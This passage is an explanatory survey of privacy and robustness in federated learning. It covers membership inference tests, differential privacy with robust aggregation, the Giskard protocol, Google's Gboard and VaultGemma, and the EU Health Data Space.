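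Even a generator that captures every relationship can make results look too certain. Suppose a hospital measures 1,000 patients and the values have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average is 1/√1000, or about 0.032, and privacy noise with an error of 0.05 raises it to about 0.059. If the hospital then releases 100,000 synthetic patient records, an analyst who treats them as real people will calculate a standard error of 0.003, about 19 times too small. The analyst's "95%" confidence interval would contain the true average only about 8% of the time, and generating more records would lower that percentage further.

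One remedy is to generate several data sets, each from a different model that fits the noisy statistics. The differences between the results from these data sets show how uncertain the answer is.

The challenge assumed that one organisation holds all the real data. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026) studies the case where several organisations generate synthetic data together, and tests membership inference attacks at several privacy levels.

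### An independent test with an untrusted server

The attacks on synthetic data used only what the data holder had released, not what participants send to a server in federated learning. NIST, the US standards institute, set up a red-teaming exercise to test whether differential privacy protects genomic data from the server in this setting. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an entry to the 2025 event.

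Four participants each trained a model on genetic data from soybean plants to predict the colour of the seed coat. The attacker controlled the server, could query each participant's model, and learned from one dishonest participant which plants were in its training data. For each of 73 plants, the attacker had to identify which participant, if any, had trained on it. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack combined the outputs of seven attack models with a measure of how well the participant's model fitted each plant. A separate simulation measured how well joint training worked at the same privacy levels.

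| Privacy level | Plants assigned correctly | Accuracy of jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 53% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would get about 26% of the plants right, so the attack failed at ε = 10, but the jointly trained model had learned little. An ε of 200 offers no meaningful formal protection, yet the noise still made the attack less successful. The next best entry at ε = 200 got 29% right, and with only 73 plants, the attack's lead over it could be due to chance.

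De Carvalho Bertoli also tested the attack on the dishonest participant's model, using 116 plants whose status was known. At ε = 200, the attack found four of the 13 members with no more than one false alarm among the 103 outsiders. A simpler attack found 12 of the 13 members without privacy protection but none at ε = 200, so an auditor who used only that attack would have missed the remaining leak.

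The conditions favoured the attacker. There were few plants, each with 125,767 genetic variants, so the models could easily memorise their training data. The attacked models also trained for 100 passes over the data, far more than is usual in a round of federated learning. The accuracy figures in the table come from different models, trained for 50 rounds on evenly divided data, and are probably optimistic. Both the table and the invoice competition show that accuracy can fall a lot even at an ε of 8 or 10, though here the protected unit was a single record.

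### Tests of privacy and poisoning together

Allouah and colleagues tested both threats at once in experiments accompanying their proofs, but combined attackers with strong formal privacy only for a tiny model and seven participants.

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, also combines the two and presents the result as a framework for banks and hospitals. The paper is dated November 2024 but appeared as a preprint in September 2026. It uses 12,000 computer-generated records with 24 features, divided among 20 simulated participants. Five of them were attackers who reversed the direction of their updates and doubled their size.

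When some participants were dishonest, ordinary averaging gave an F1 score of 0.03 for the rarer class, compared with 0.72 when everyone was honest. A trimmed mean raised the score to 0.39, but adding privacy noise lowered it to 0.12. Accuracy with both the trimmed mean and the noise was 65%, below the about 70% that a model would have reached by always predicting the more common class.

The privacy guarantee is also much weaker than it looks. Nayak's formula for ε assumes each participant has a one-in-20 chance of taking part in any round, which gives an ε of about 9 for the main experiment. But in the algorithm, all 20 take part in every round. A standard calculation for 60 such rounds with a noise multiplier of 0.2 gives an ε of about 900. The noise therefore removed most of the benefit of the robust rule without providing meaningful formal privacy. This loss fits the weak theoretical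 guarantees for the trimmed mean under noise. The experiment used artificial data and only one type of attack, so it can't show how well the method would work in a real bank or hospital.

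## What has been built and deployed by 2026

By 2026, Google was training the language models in its phone keyboard on data from millions of devices, with a formal privacy guarantee and little or no loss of quality. Giskard, a protocol that combines such a guarantee with robust aggregation, was still a prototype. It would need far too much communication to train even a small neural network.

### Giskard: a private median without a server

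*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which participants find the median of their updates by voting, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't compute it. The protocol came from a French research project unconnected with ELSA.

The four honest hospitals have updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and there is one attacker. All updates must lie between −2 and 2. The first public guess is 0, and each hospital votes 1 if its update is at or below the guess and 0 otherwise. Three votes of 1 would mean the median is at or below 0, but only the attacker might vote 1, so the next guess is 1, halfway between 0 and 2. Each further guess halves the remaining range. The attacker can vote as it likes, but it has only one vote per guess, so the search still ends between 1.0 and 1.1.

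Votes also reveal something about the data, so Giskard hides them:

1. Before training starts, the participants agree on a random seed, which assigns them to small committees arranged in a tree.
2. For each guess, every participant splits its vote into secret shares and sends one to each member of a committee at the bottom of the tree. A few shares reveal nothing, but enough of them together determine the vote.
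3. The committee checks that each hidden vote b is valid by computing b(1 − b) from the shares, which gives zero only if b is 0 or 1. It replaces any invalid vote with 0.
4. The members add up the hidden votes and pass the total, still hidden, to the committee above them.
5. The top committee adds Gaussian noise that its members generate jointly. It then reveals the noisy total and announces the next guess.

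The participants do this for all the model's parameters at once. They see the noisy totals and the final median, but nobody sees another participant's update or vote unless a quarter or more of a committee's members collude. Giskard therefore requires that fewer than a quarter of all participants are malicious, and assigning them to committees at random makes it very unlikely that any committee has too many of them. The proof assumes that the attackers are fixed before the random assignment and that messages arrive within a known time, which is hard to ensure with phones.

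Because Giskard adds noise to the vote counts rather than to the updates, the resulting miscount has the same effect as a few extra attackers. The amount of noise depends on ρ (rho), the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy, and ε is at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Since one participant votes in every count, the variance of the noise has to be

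(rounds × parameters × guesses) / 2ρ

Allouah and colleagues trained a 431,080-parameter network to read digits. For a network of that size, with ten guesses and ρ = 1, a single round needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1,470 votes. That noise would overwhelm a vote among 100 hospitals but is negligible among a million participants, where even over 800 rounds it rises only to about 4% of the votes. Giskard can therefore combine strong privacy with a useful model only in very large groups.

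No group of that size has run it. Touat and colleagues measured the cost of each cryptographic step on one workstation and calculated the total for up to a million participants. With 10% attackers and ten guesses, the first version of their paper put the busiest participant's traffic for one model parameter at 8.5 GB in a network of 1,000 and 77 GB in a network of a million. The revised version gives between 392 GB and 1.99 TB. Even 392 GB would take 52 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, and at that amount per parameter the digit network would need about 170 petabytes per participant in every round.

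The tree does help with scaling to more participants. In the first version's figures, a network a thousand times larger needed only nine times the resources. With a million participants and 5% attackers, the busiest participant sent and received 1,775 times less data than if a single committee had done all the work, though total traffic was higher.

The accuracy tests in the first version used 100 participants, 25 of them attackers, and computed the median without the cryptography. Under four kinds of attack, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that achieved by two standard robust rules. On small colour photographs, the gap reached 2.7 points. Touat and colleagues also considered SMEA and CAFCOR, which have stronger proven guarantees under noise, but judged both too demanding to run on hidden data.

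Secure aggregation needs far fewer resources without robustness. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for phones in which each device splits its whole update into secret shares for a small committee of other devices. The committee members add up the shares they receive, and the server combines their results into the total. For 100,000 devices and 100,000 parameters, DisAgg is 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol. But it assumes an honest-but-curious server and doesn't limit the damage from false updates.

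### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to suggest and correct words. Google originally trained them by ordinary federated learning, which keeps the text on the phone. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) still recovered the words a user had typed from updates to Gboard's next-word model, with high accuracy and largely in the right order. Adding local noise did not stop the attack.

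*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had trained more than twenty Gboard models with differential privacy by 2023, at values of ρ between 0.2 and 2. The protected unit was all the data on one device. The paper also gives ε for seven of the models, ranging from 5.1 to 9.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a live test in the United States, the private next-word model was 0.11% more accurate than the non-private one it replaced, but users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often.

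This loss is far smaller than the one in ELSA's invoice competition. One likely reason is that at least 6,500 devices took part in each round, compared with about 100 invoice providers, so the useful signal was much larger relative to the noise. The models were also small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

The guarantee relied on an honest-but-curious server to add the noise. It covered only "well-behaved" devices, which clipped their own updates. Two models also used secure aggregation, but it protects less well against a dishonest operator. An operator can send specially constructed messages through the protocol to learn about one targeted person (*Confidential Federated Computations*, 2024).

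Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates. The server can decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is designed to keep even the machine's operator out and can prove which program it is running. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log for the exact programs that may process its data. The approved program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the result.

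This is no longer federated learning in the usual sense, because the data leave the phone. Google proposed a broader definition in 2024, based on participants' control over how their data are used. Outsiders can now inspect the program that provides the privacy guarantee, which was impossible when it ran on Google's ordinary servers. The system also stops the operator from rerunning a finished round to collect several noisy versions of the same result and average out the noise.

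Collecting the data first also reduces the noise needed. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on wifi at the time. In 38 days, it trained a Japanese model on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that had been available. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also spread each phone's contributions evenly over the training run, as it did for an English model with 11.8 million uploads:

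| English model, 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model with ρ = 0.215 did as well as the production model (ρ = 0.641) on measures including typing speed and how often people changed words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

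Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller, referring to the drop in ρ from 0.641 to 0.215. The upper bound on ε falls by less than half, from 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both guarantees are stronger than these ε values suggest. With Gaussian noise, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the phones that did not take part can correctly flag at most about 12% of those that did at ρ = 0.641, and at most about 5% at ρ = 0.215.

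The new design also gives some protection against malicious phones, because the server's program does the clipping and a phone can't skip it. But a phone can still upload false text, and someone who controls many phones can upload a lot of it. Daly and colleagues report no robust aggregation rule or poisoning tests.

Users now have to trust the hardware. Researchers regularly find ways to extract secrets from trusted execution environments, and in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect them to find more. Their system at Google runs secure aggregation inside such an environment, so individual data stay encrypted even if the hardware is compromised. It is meant to measure how well Android's safety features work, and it computes sums rather than training models.

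### A language model trained with differential privacy

The largest Gboard model trained in the new system has 10 million parameters. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy on data it already held. According to Google's technical report, the privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences.

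Differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. Google compared its overall performance to that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. Differential privacy makes facts that appear rarely in the training data the hardest to learn.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers only its original training data. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on patient records, those records get no such protection unless the fine-tuning also uses differential privacy. Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* nonetheless described the model as safer for confidential information in healthcare and finance.

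### Hospitals and the European Health Data Space

Hospital federations have usually relied on keeping data in place. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Compared with a model trained on public scans from 231 patients, the joint model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target and 23% better at outlining its full extent. Most of that gain probably came from far more data. The scans stayed in the hospitals, but the model had no differential privacy guarantee, so the study doesn't show how much such a guarantee would have reduced accuracy.

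Cryptographic protection for hospitals is at an earlier stage. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) proposes a protocol for federated learning on recordings of brain activity. Participants can check that the server gives them consistent keys, but the protocol assumes that everyone is honest while they register those keys.

EU law takes a different approach to research on health data. Under the European Health Data Space regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/327), researchers apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Hospitals and other data holders must then supply the data to that body. Researchers normally get anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if their purpose requires it. They must work in a secure processing environment, a computer system that logs their access and lets them take out only non-personal results. Patients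 can opt out, with some exceptions. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but these rules apply to most kinds of data only from March 2029, and to genetic and some other data from March 2031.

Unlike federated learning, a secure processing environment brings the data to one place, much as Google's new keyboard system does. This makes poisoning easier to detect, because someone can inspect the records, but a break-in would expose more data. It also doesn't solve one of ELSA's problems, which is that a trained model may reveal who was in its training data. It therefore isn't obvious when such a model counts as a non-personal result, and the regulation doesn't require differential privacy. The two approaches can be combined by running federated learning between secure environments in different countries.

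### Training over the internet

Strangers can also train a model together when no private data is involved. In May 2025, the American start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers around the world used their own computers to generate answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines used those answers to improve the model by reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 was slightly better at mathematics and programming than QwQ-32B, the model it started from.

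Volunteers might save money by running a smaller model or submitting made-up answers, so they had to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with every answer. A trusted validator could recompute those calculations much faster than the volunteer had generated the answer, and reject the work if the fingerprints didn't match. The system also fixed which problems each volunteer received, so nobody could pick the easy ones. Automatic tests then checked whether the answers were right.

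These checks work because the validator can see everything the volunteer used. The problems were public, and the system protected no private data. A hospital can't let a validator repeat its calculations without handing over its patients' records, and even a correct calculation doesn't show that the records are genuine.

### What deployments cannot show

Years of use without a known incident are weak evidence that a system is private. Someone with a released model can run a membership inference attack on their own computer, where neither the operator nor the victim can detect it. Google's public log lists the programs that may read people's typing, but it can't show whether someone has broken into the hardware that runs them.

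Poisoning can also go unnoticed. Google's live test measured averages over millions of devices, and an attack that changed the suggestions after one politician's name would hardly affect overall typing speed.

Operators also decide what to publish. Google has released far more detail about Gboard than most companies have about comparable systems, including the values of ρ and the number of devices. But its 2026 paper includes no test attacks on the finished models, and it was outside researchers who showed in 2022 that the earlier design could reveal what people typed.
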